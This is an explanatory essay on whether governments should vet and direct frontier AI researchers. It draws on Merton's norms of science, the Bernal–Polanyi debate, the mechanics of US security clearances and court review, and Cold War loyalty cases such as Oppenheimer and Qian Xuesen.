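# Security clearance and state direction of AI researchers: effects on scientific openness and autonomy

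## What openness and autonomy mean in science

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive classified information, which is information the government has marked secret by law, with penalties for disclosure. Governments have required clearances for scientists in fields they consider vital to national security, most famously nuclear physics, and some have also told those scientists what to work on. People now debate whether governments should do the same with those who build the most capable AI models, most of whom work for private companies known as frontier labs.

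AI is a new field, but what society gains and loses when the state controls a science is an old question. The state can make three demands of researchers: *loyalty*, which determines who may do the work; *secrecy*, which determines who may know about it; and *direction*, which determines what the work is. These demands often occur together, but they don't have to. A state can check a chemist's background and then let her publish everything, or fund a crash programme against a crop disease without keeping any of the work secret.

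Security clearance and state direction can keep a weapon from a rival, or delay it, and put a great deal of talent to work on one urgent problem at the same time. The losses are harder to define than these gains. They concern *openness*, the practice of sharing methods and results so that other researchers can check and use them, and *autonomy*, researchers' power to choose problems, judge results by their own standards, speak, refuse and leave. From the 1930s on, sociologists and scientists disputed why science should need either.

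### Merton's four norms

The usual starting point is *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to set out the rules to which scientists hold one another. He identified four. He admitted that nobody had written them down, and inferred them from scientists' habits, their writing about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague broke the code. The rules serve a goal, "the extension of certified knowledge", but scientists also believe them to be right in themselves.

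*Universalism* means that scientists judge a claim by the evidence and by its fit with what they already know, never by the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process (the industrial method of making ammonia). The same norm requires that careers be open to talent, because excluding competent people slows the growth of knowledge. His example is Charles II, who reproved the Royal Society for trying to keep out the statistician John Graunt, a tradesman, and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found.

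Merton used *communism*, which later writers tend to call communalism, to mean common ownership of scientific findings. A discoverer gets recognition and very little else. Because recognition depends on publication, scientists have both ambition and duty as reasons to publish. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton thought that scientists condemn it even when it serves no ulterior motive. For example, they admired Henry Cavendish but also disapproved of him for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

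*Disinterestedness*, as Merton described it, relies on scrutiny by other experts rather than on scientists being nobler than other people, for which he saw no satisfactory evidence. He thought fraud was rare in science because other experts can test a result, which places scientists under "rigorous policing" with few parallels elsewhere. Finally, *organized skepticism* means suspending judgment until the evidence is in, and applying the same scrutiny to beliefs that a church, a business or a government would rather leave unexamined.

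Loyalty requirements conflict most directly with universalism. That norm forbids restricting scientific careers on grounds other than competence, so a state violates it by removing a competent researcher because of her relatives, birthplace or opinions. Secrecy conflicts with communism by definition. It also weakens disinterestedness and skepticism, because Merton explained scientific honesty by the ability of outsiders to test the work, and secrecy leaves only a few cleared colleagues able to read a report and find its mistakes.

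State direction fits awkwardly with Merton's norms, because none of the four gives a scientist the right to choose her own problem. In a later note, Merton accepted that a nation's circumstances may steer its scientists toward some problems and away from others, but not that national taste should settle which answers are valid. Direction does threaten disinterestedness when an official patron replaces scientific peers, since Merton expected people to start evading the rules once they answered mainly to laymen who could not check them. But a state that chooses the topic without interfering with the results breaks none of the four norms, so a defence of free choice of problems has to come from elsewhere.

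### Loyalty to the state as a competing code

Merton came to the norms of science through the case of Nazi Germany. Storer's *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers traces Merton's first references to the norms of pure science to a 1937 talk, and suggests that the destruction of "non-Aryan science" under Hitler had drawn attention to how a science can lose its autonomy. The published version, *Science and the Social Order* (Merton, 1938), argued that science develops persistently only in societies of a certain kind, and that a change in a country's institutions may curtail or even prevent it.

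State control brings a scientist's duties to science into conflict with duties to the state. In a liberal order, a scientist can meet both without much strain because the state leaves scientific standards alone. Once the state takes over the universities, science begins to "compete at times with loyalty to the state", a phrase of Merton's that *Merton Redux* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) revives. The Nazi regime dismissed scholars for their descent and politics, and its supporters then turned on those who remained. Johannes Stark, a physicist who headed a state research institute, attacked Heisenberg, Schrödinger, von Laue and Planck for not cutting themselves off from what he called the "Jewish physics" of Einstein. Loyalty was by then more than a condition of employment, because satisfying Stark also required physicists to judge a theory by its author.

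The official justification was more moderate. In a speech that Merton cites in the 1942 essay, Bernhard Rust, the education minister, claimed that the government had removed Marxists as followers of a political doctrine, not as representatives of science. In any loyalty programme, whether in a democracy or a dictatorship, the authorities exclude people on grounds outside their work and declare the work itself unaffected. Whether that is true has to be checked case by case.

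Merton also saw the state directing research. The regime prized chemistry for its practical value, and he predicted that a long turn away from theory would probably lower scientific achievement. For Merton, this is why scientists defend "pure" research. His 1938 essay, as reproduced in First Things' *Purity and objectivity*, says that science must not become "the handmaiden of theology or economy or state", because accepting an outside test of usefulness or piety gives the outside institution control.

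Merton was careful about extending an argument built on the Third Reich to democracies. He treated it only as a provisional assumption that democracy gives science the most room, and he listed absolute rulers who had founded great academies, including Louis XIV and Peter the Great. He also held that dictatorship organizes and concentrates hostilities to science that are scattered in liberal societies. On that view, the difference is one of degree, and the German case shows where the pressure leads when nothing resists it. But it doesn't show how much pressure a democracy with courts, rival employers and a free press can apply before the science suffers.

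### Planned science against self-governing science

According to Turner (2007), in *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, one of Merton's targets was the belief, common on the Left, that science offers a model for the whole of society. Its best-known British exponent was the crystallographer and Marxist J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his 1939 book of the same name, Bernal (1938) argued that people no longer had to accept hunger, disease and war as facts of nature. In his view, these persisted because of outdated political and economic systems, and a serious, well-funded scientific effort could find and remove the causes of much that still looked incurable.

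Bernal's case for planning science is partly moral, but it also includes a claim about truth. In his view, science that is unaware of its social role becomes a tool of whatever forces happen to be strong, and these destroy "the spirit of free inquiry". Scientists left undirected by society are therefore not independent, because money and war already determine which problems they work on. Conscious planning would put resources where ignorance does the most harm and extend research to subjects that scientists had neglected, including how discoveries are made ("We have no science of science"). Bernal knew that discoveries are unpredictable, but he argued that partial foresight is possible and is enough to act on.

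Bernal did not imagine this as a chain of command. Scientists, he wrote, already subordinate themselves to a common purpose without orders, because each sees that only "willing collaboration" will get him to his goal. He says little in the essay about how a planning body would choose between projects, or what would happen to a scientist who disagreed with the choice. By 1949 his position, as The Spectator (1949) summarized it, was that modern research needs a degree of central but democratic planning to be free and efficient. The New York Review of Books points out that he described administrative techniques any government could use to exploit science, but assumed that only a socialist one would.

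His most persistent critic was Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist at Manchester. When Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935, the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin told him that the pursuit of truth for its own sake was an outdated idea, according to *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012). *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) contains the mature version of his reply.

Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their work without anyone giving them orders, because each adjusts to the results that the others publish. He contrasted them with women shelling peas together, whose efforts are not coordinated because they would shell just as many in separate rooms. Scientists isolated in this way would each run out of problems after working through those that existing knowledge suggested.

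Suppose a group of helpers has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces equally and work alone, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a full duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member would alone. The effective method is for everyone to build one puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever someone places a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible. If a single person directs every move, the group becomes only as effective as that person. This method needs openness, because the helpers must see the board, and autonomy, because each must be free to act on what they see.

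Polanyi's other argument is that research cannot be planned for its uses, because they are too hard to foresee. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither man could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If the experts could not foresee an application forty years after the theory appeared, Einstein could hardly have aimed at it, and no planner could have commissioned it. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi concluded. However, the example also counts in favour of state direction, because the bomb itself came out of a secret government programme with a fixed goal.

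In Polanyi's republic of science, autonomy belongs to the profession more than to the individual, and scientists have no right to do as they please. Referees reject papers that look implausible, and appointments go to those whom other scientists rate highly. No one can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and this overlap maintains common standards from astronomy to medicine. Such autonomy is compatible with government money, so long as scientific opinion guides who gets it.

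Polanyi proved less than he claimed. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, objects that Polanyi's jigsaw story shows that central direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. That seems right for anything short of total control. In the story, somebody has also already decided that the puzzle matters and is urgent, so the argument does not apply to a state that chooses the puzzle and then leaves the helpers alone. His historical evidence is thin as well. In 1945 the body that advised on grants to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. The lists were vague, and the universities took almost no notice. Polanyi took this to show that central authority cannot improve on spontaneous growth, but the Royal Society could only recommend, so its failure is little evidence about a ministry that can hire, fund and dismiss.

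He also made two exceptions that are important for any state programme. He set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, and he allowed that in an emergency "all scientists willingly apply their gifts" to public tasks. With "willingly", he comes surprisingly close to Bernal. Both men relied on scientists agreeing with the purpose of the work, and both said little about what happens when scientists disagree with it.

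### Whether scientists live by the norms

From the 1970s on, sociologists criticised Merton on other grounds. They went into laboratories and found people who guarded their ideas and kept quiet about their findings, according to Issues in Science and Technology. In a 1974 study, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who analysed the moon rocks during the Apollo missions, and concluded that for every norm they also followed a counter-norm. They judged claims partly by who had made them, kept results to themselves, served the interests of their own circle, and clung to their theories despite contrary evidence. Mitroff argued that science needs both sets of rules, since a researcher without stubborn commitment might drop a good idea at the first objection.

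If Mitroff was right, secrecy is already part of science before any state imposes it. But choosing to withhold a result is very different from being ordered to. A geologist who withholds a result until she is sure of it decides for herself when to publish, and her wish for credit gives her a reason to do so. A researcher under a secrecy order may never be allowed to publish, even if she wants to.

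John Ziman, a physicist who turned to the study of science, argued in *Real Science* (2000) that most scientists do not work in conditions like those of Merton's university. He described industrial science as proprietary, because the employer owns the results and need not release them, and commissioned, because someone orders the work for a practical end. In his account, industrial researchers work on local technical problems under the authority of managers and are valued as expert problem-solvers. Frontier labs, which already keep many of their methods secret, resemble Ziman's picture far more than Merton's.

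Merton's norms do not accurately describe how scientists behave, but they are still useful as a standard for judging that behaviour. Merton had a good argument for using them this way. In 1914, German, French and English scholars accused one another of nationalist bias and dishonest science, and Merton observed that bias is a reproach only to people who accept universalism as the standard. Judging a state's actions by these norms means comparing researchers' openness and autonomy before and after its demands. Comparing a laboratory whose staff hold security clearances with an ideal university would wrongly attribute to the state restrictions that an employer had already imposed.

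Four questions make that comparison possible for each case, whether the researchers are physicists, geneticists or AI engineers:

1. Who may work? This covers formal exclusions, and also the people who stay away because they expect to fail the test.
2. Who may know? The answer includes colleagues inside the programme as well as the outsiders who might have caught an error.
3. Who chooses the problems? A state may set only the goal, or it may also settle the methods and decide which answers count as correct.
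4. Who may refuse, speak or leave, and at what cost to their careers?

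## How a security clearance works

The US government decides who may work on a secret project, and who may know about it, mainly through security clearances. Suppose an AI company wins a contract to adapt one of its models for a defence agency and wants to assign a researcher to the work. She became a US citizen in her twenties, her parents live in Shanghai, she has fallen behind on credit card payments, and she smoked cannabis in graduate school.

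### Sponsorship, questionnaire and investigation

A researcher cannot apply for a clearance herself. Her employer must sponsor her, and to do so it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's ruling that a company may receive classified information. A company cannot nominate itself for one, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. A government office or an already cleared contractor must nominate it and show that a specific contract requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, then checks the company, its parent companies and its private equity backers for foreign influence. A lab without classified work therefore has no ordinary way to clear its staff, and researchers can't get clearances in advance to make themselves easier to hire.

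A researcher applying for a clearance first completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire that covers ten years of homes and jobs, along with her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check her answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological or medical examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

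### How an adjudicator weighs the results

A trained official called an adjudicator decides her case under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4. The guidelines come from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for national security positions as the Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that count against a person and facts that can offset them.

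The adjudicator is supposed to judge the whole person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and how likely the applicant is to repeat it. But "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." Unlike a criminal court, which gives the benefit of the doubt to the accused, the clearance system turns away some trustworthy people to avoid admitting a spy.

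Her parents in Shanghai are the most serious problem. Foreign relatives do not disqualify anyone automatically, but the adjudicator must consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on her through them, and whether that government is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. Long and deep ties to the United States count in her favour, as does reporting foreign contacts promptly. She can do little else about this concern, because it arises from where her parents live.

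Her credit card debt matters because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets, and because unpaid bills may indicate poor self-control. She can ease the concern by keeping to a repayment plan, or by showing that the debt came from something largely outside her control, such as illness or a lost job, and that she acted responsibly. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it could come from espionage.

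Her cannabis use counts even if it was legal in her state, because the guidelines follow the federal list of controlled substances. Use that ended years ago is usually forgivable, especially if she signs a statement promising to abstain. Current use is disqualifying because the Bond Amendment, a 2008 statute, bars agencies from clearing anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled substance, and agencies cannot waive this ban.

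Two other guidelines directly affect scientific openness. In the guideline on outside activities, the Security Executive Agent lists any work, even voluntary, for a foreign organization, or for any organization that discusses or publishes material on "protected technology," as a possible ground for refusal. Read literally, that could include much ordinary academic work, such as refereeing for a foreign journal. The security office can approve such activities, so in practice a researcher must ask permission for things that other scientists do without asking. The guideline on protected information covers companies' proprietary information as well as state secrets, so a careless remark at a conference about a former employer's methods may count against her.

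An agency can also grant a waiver despite a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person "clearly outweighs" the security concern, or it can grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. This discretion probably helps a specialist with scarce skills more than a junior colleague with the same family ties and debts.

A foreign citizen cannot hold an ordinary clearance, even as a permanent resident. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows an exception when an agency has a compelling need for a non-citizen's special expertise. This exception, called a Limited Access Authorization, is for a specific project, goes no higher than Secret, and excludes anything the United States would not release to the person's own country. A U.S. citizen who is also a citizen of another country can still qualify for an ordinary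 clearance, because the Security Executive Agent does not treat a second citizenship as disqualifying in itself.

### Silence, need to know and continuous vetting

If the adjudicator approves the researcher, she becomes eligible for access to classified information. Before she sees any, she must sign a non-disclosure agreement, in which she promises never to reveal classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it. The promise has no end date, so it still binds her after she changes jobs or retires.

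Even then, she may see only what her job requires, a rule known as "need to know." Dividing a project this way is called *compartmentalization*. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle her to read every Top Secret document, and trying to look beyond her part of the project is a security violation. In terms of Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, she can see only the pieces on her corner of the table, and the managers decide how large that corner is.

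The checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA ended nearly all of these reviews in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them. Computers search records for new arrests, debts and other warning signs and alert security staff. She must also report some things herself, including foreign travel and close friendships with foreigners. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* includes separate directives on these duties and on using people's public social media posts in vetting.

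People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also accept *prepublication review*, the duty to submit their writing to a government office before publishing it. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled against him without hearing oral argument and awarded the government his profits from the book. Three justices dissented.

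Snepp's offence was skipping the review, whether or not he had revealed a secret. A scientist under the same duty must therefore submit a paper even when she is sure it is harmless, and wait for an answer before sharing it with colleagues. Reviewers have a strong reason to be cautious, because they will be blamed for a leak but probably not for a delay.

### How long it takes

In February 2026 Alissa Czyz, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified to a House subcommittee about these delays. According to her testimony, *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases in January to March 2025, against a goal of 114. The average for all cases was higher.

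Waiting times have since fallen. The average for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones, rose to 220 days in the summer of 2025 and dropped to 148 in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. The new target is 75 days. Most of the improvement came from the investigation itself, which took 157 days in mid-2025 and 67 by the spring of 2026, or 82 with the slowest tenth included.

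Employees of private companies seem to wait somewhat longer. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 227 days for contractors, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), compared with 205 across the government. The U.S. Intelligence Community tells applicants to its own agencies to expect nine to twelve months.

The government is trying to speed up the process in several ways. Software now approves the simplest cases without a human adjudicator at 39 of a planned 68 agencies. DCSA has begun to introduce a shorter questionnaire and lets applicants check their case's progress online. It also uses AI, which an agency official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a person. Overall waiting times have not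 improved on the scale that headline suggests. A new computer system for the whole process was due in 2019 and is now expected in 2027, but Czyz did not consider its schedule reliable.

Many people can start work before their case is complete, because agencies can make a preliminary decision after a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start this way. But that estimate includes many jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half the agencies supplied data. A researcher who needs classified files for her project may start her job and still wait months before she can do much work on it.

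All these figures need some caution, because GAO (2025) found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed were unreliable and concluded that much of the data given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process takes. The recent gains may also not last. Czyz reported that continuous vetting, which monitors people who already have clearances, produced about 30,000 alerts a quarter in 2023 and more than 100,000 by mid-2025. Someone has to look into the serious ones, and this extra work is one reason DCSA's backlog has grown again since January 2026, lengthening the queue for new applicants.

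### What a court can review

If an agency refuses or revokes a researcher's clearance, she can usually get written reasons, reply to them and appeal inside the executive branch. Contractor employees can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She generally cannot ask an ordinary court to decide whether the agency was right.

The main authority for this is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, earlier convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal, and the Court had to decide whether that board could examine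 the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

The Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing a clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that a refusal is a prediction about whether a person might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, rather than a judgment of character. The prediction may rest on matters "completely unrelated to conduct," such as close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun thought that outsiders without security expertise could not sensibly review such a prediction or decide how much risk was acceptable. The board could check only that the job required a clearance, that the Navy had refused one, and that it had followed the proper procedure.

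This is nearly the opposite of Merton's universalism, which requires that scientists' careers depend on competence alone. It also makes revocation a powerful tool, because the agency doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his influence over nuclear policy in 1954 through a clearance hearing rather than a trial.

The scope of *Egan* is disputed. Fisher argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that the case began as a narrow question about what Congress intended in a statute, but that officials have since cited it to support far broader presidential powers. The opinion supports part of his argument, since it describes courts as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Congress could therefore probably create a right of review for cleared researchers. A few months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court also allowed a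 dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims.

Recent cases have tested whether a president can revoke clearances to punish people. In 2025 President Trump revoked clearances from people including Joe Biden, former Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers (ACLU of D.C., *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*). One of Zaid's clients had made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid sued, claiming the revocation was retaliation for his legal work. The government argued that courts could not review the decision (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*). In December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, ruled that the order could not apply to Zaid (PBS, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*), and Zaid got his clearance back while the case continued.

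The government appealed. Its lawyers argued that the Constitution lets the executive branch decide who has access to secrets and that judges may not second-guess those decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argued that the executive may not use clearances to punish lawyers for representing unpopular clients. The appeals court set argument for 14 May 2026, according to *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* (Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues, 2026).

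The two sides are arguing about different questions. *Egan* concerned a prediction about one man's reliability, which a judge is badly placed to make. Whether a president acted out of revenge is a question of motive, which courts routinely decide. In practice, though, an agency can usually find some security concern to cite, because it has thirteen guidelines to draw on and must resolve every doubt against the individual. Zaid's case was unusual because the president had publicly insulted him and suggested that he might have committed treason. A researcher who loses her clearance after criticizing a programme is unlikely to have such evidence.

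Other recent decisions offer her limited help. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that *Egan* limits what judges may review but does not remove their power to hear such cases, as Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported. The employee, who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for a discrimination complaint, still lost. In July 2026 another appeals court ruled that intelligence agencies must follow their own dismissal rules, including the right to an internal appeal, as Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* describes. That case concerned jobs, not clearances. Courts seem more willing to make an agency follow its own procedures than to question its conclusion.

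### Why screening flags so many innocent people

In *Egan*, the Court quoted an earlier description of clearance decisions as "an inexact science at best." The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, showed how inexact these decisions are in a 2003 report on the polygraph. The Energy Department had begun giving polygraph tests to scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories after a spy scare in 1999, and many of the scientists objected.

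Imagine 10,000 laboratory employees, of whom 10 are spies. The examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, which means 8 of them. In the report's example, a reasonably accurate polygraph at this setting also wrongly flags about 16% of honest people. There are 9,990 honest employees, so about 1,598 of them fail along with the 8 spies. The chance that someone who fails is really a spy is

8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%, or about 1 in 200.

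If examiners make the test lenient enough that only about 40 honest people fail, it catches just 2 of the 10 spies. This problem arises mostly because spies are rare. Even a far better test that caught the same 8 spies and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest staff would flag about 100 innocent people, more than 12 for every spy caught. The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare, including a search of bank records or a question about foreign relatives.

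A failed polygraph does not have to end a career. The Security Executive Agent forbids action based only on an examiner's reading of the test, so investigators are supposed to look further. But they would have to investigate 1,606 people with no good way of telling which 8 are spies, and the 2 spies who passed might attract less suspicion than before. The National Academies concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

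Defenders of screening reply that it does more than catch spies. A spy who expects a polygraph may never apply, and a nervous applicant may confess to something that investigators would otherwise have missed. Both effects depend on people believing in the test, not on its accuracy, and the National Academies accepted that they could be real. That is a reason not to judge a clearance system by the number of spies it catches, but deterrence is very hard to test because nobody can count the spies who never applied.

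Vetting also deters honest people. The Performance Accountability Council, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, acknowledges that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work rather than be vetted. It gives no number, and nobody knows whether vetting deters more spies than good scientists.

### Employer checks, export licences and "born secret" information

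A clearance is only one of the checks a researcher may face. Companies vet their own staff, and export law can limit what a foreign colleague may see even when nothing is classified. Under the *deemed-export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. An engineer from China on a work visa might therefore need a licence to read a chip design that her American colleague can open freely. Published information and most basic research meant for publication are exempt, so the rule is much less likely to restrict a scientist who publishes openly than one who works on trade secrets.

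| | Who decides | On what grounds | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A federal agency | Loyalty, reliability and exposure to pressure, under SEAD-4 | Internal appeal; courts rarely review the merits |
| Employer's vetting | The company | Its own policy, within employment, privacy and discrimination law | Internal complaint, or a lawsuit if the company broke the law |
| Deemed-export licence | The Commerce Department, for most civilian technology | The technology, its use and the person's nationality or permanent residence | The employer can appeal within the department; little access to courts |

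The differences matter most for immigrants. A permanent resident needs no deemed-export licence but cannot get an ordinary clearance. If a government moved a field from export control to classification, permanent residents working in it would immediately lose access, even though no one had found fault with them.

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides that it is secret. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. Under this *born secret* doctrine, a physicist with no clearance and no government contract could in principle work out a weapon design and have no legal right to share it. The doctrine's constitutional limits remain unclear. In 1979 the government got a court order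 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

### Vetting in the United Kingdom

Britain also grades its checks by the sensitivity of the work. A Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, mostly searches criminal, credit and security records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, adds a close examination of the applicant's finances and a long interview about her private life, but no polygraph. AI labs could also use a graded system like this.

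British vetting depends less on citizenship than the American system does. Officials usually want applicants to have lived in the country for several years, so that there are records to check, though departments reserve some posts for British nationals. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal within her department and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel can only make recommendations, and it does not hear appeals from job applicants who were refused clearance.

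## Loyalty tests in democracies: whom they remove and whom they silence

The American clearance system took shape in the early Cold War, when officials feared that Soviet agents were at work in the government and its laboratories. In those years, some scientists lost their jobs because of loyalty tests. Other people kept their jobs but became careful about what they read, said and joined. Historians can count the dismissals fairly well, but the caution is much harder to measure because nobody records the articles that people decide not to write.

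### Truman's loyalty order

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on everyone who worked in or applied to join the civilian executive branch. The FBI compared each name with its files, and if it found anything "derogatory", its agents questioned the person's neighbours and colleagues. About 150 departmental loyalty boards then decided the cases, sometimes on the word of informants the employee could not confront. Belonging to a group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations counted against an employee, and so did "sympathetic association" with one.

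At first a loyalty board needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal. From 1951 it needed only a "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty, according to Jahoda and Cook's *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952).

By mid-1952 the government had checked more than 4 million employees and applicants. Loyalty boards had dismissed or turned away 378 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, and none of those cases exposed a spy. Even in full field investigations, about 60 people passed for every one who failed, according to an official statement that Jahoda and Cook cite. Thousands of others resigned, and nobody knows how many would have passed.

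The programme also applied to people who handled no secrets. John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine, advised the federal health department and had no access to classified material. His department's board cleared him, but a central review board reopened the case on its own initiative and removed him. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the review board had no authority to reopen a case that an employee had won. The ruling helped few others, because President Eisenhower had replaced Truman's order two years earlier.

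### The California oath

In 1949 the regents who govern the University of California began requiring its staff to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. Many professors, including some who disliked communism, objected to a political test for teachers. In August 1950 the regents voted 12 to 10 to dismiss 31 people who still refused to swear, without accusing any of them of being a communist.

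The oath was nearly useless for finding spies, because a Soviet agent would have signed it. It removed people who had scruples about signing. Theoretical physics at Berkeley suffered badly. Gian Carlo Wick refused the oath and lost his post, and Geoffrey Chew resigned in protest. Wolfgang Panofsky had signed but still left for Stanford, where he later founded the accelerator laboratory.

In 1952 the California Supreme Court ordered the university to take the non-signers back. It held that state law already covered the loyalty of public employees, so the regents could not add a test of their own. The court did not rule that loyalty oaths violated academic freedom, and the returning professors still had to take the state's oath. By then several of the dismissed professors had found work elsewhere, which was much harder for Italian professors who refused Mussolini's oath in 1931. American science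 probably lost less than Berkeley did, since other universities gained the people Berkeley drove out.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In December 1953 the AEC suspended his clearance and sent him a letter containing 24 charges. Nearly all concerned his communist friends and relatives, the left-wing causes he had supported, and a lie he had told security officers. The last charge was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

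Oppenheimer's lie was serious. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a man who could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months before reporting the approach, and then invented a story in which the Soviets' contact had approached three people. He later said he made up the details to protect Chevalier.

A three-man panel heard the case over four weeks in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with atomic secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners then upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The only dissenter on each body was a scientist, the chemist Ward Evans on the panel and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission.

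Because a clearance decision is a prediction about risk, the panel could find Oppenheimer loyal and still vote against him. But the government had known about Chevalier for years. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer regardless of what was in his file, calling him "absolutely essential to the project." The AEC reviewed the file in 1947 and cleared him unanimously. By 1954 he had given unwelcome advice about the hydrogen bomb, and the AEC's chairman was Lewis Strauss, whom he had once humiliated before Congress. The commissioners dropped the hydrogen bomb from their stated reasons and relied on his character and associations, but other government scientists still had good reason to conclude that they could lose their clearances for giving unwelcome advice.

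In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance, citing a "flawed process" and affirming his loyalty.

Several physicists close to Oppenheimer had already suffered more, with less publicity. Two of his former students, David Bohm and Bernard Peters, left the country. Another, Ross Lomanitz, had to work as a labourer. Oppenheimer's brother Frank lost his university post and spent years as a cattle rancher in Colorado, unable to get a job in physics. A clearance programme alone could not have done this, since most university physics involved no secrets. It also depended on universities and other employers treating suspicion as a reason not to hire.

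### Qian Xuesen and the cost of exclusion

Qian Xuesen moved from China to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

Qian lost his clearance the following year, after the FBI linked him to a communist group that had met in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied ever having joined the party. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years the government held a deportation order against him but would not let him leave, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, while American diplomats were negotiating with China over prisoners.

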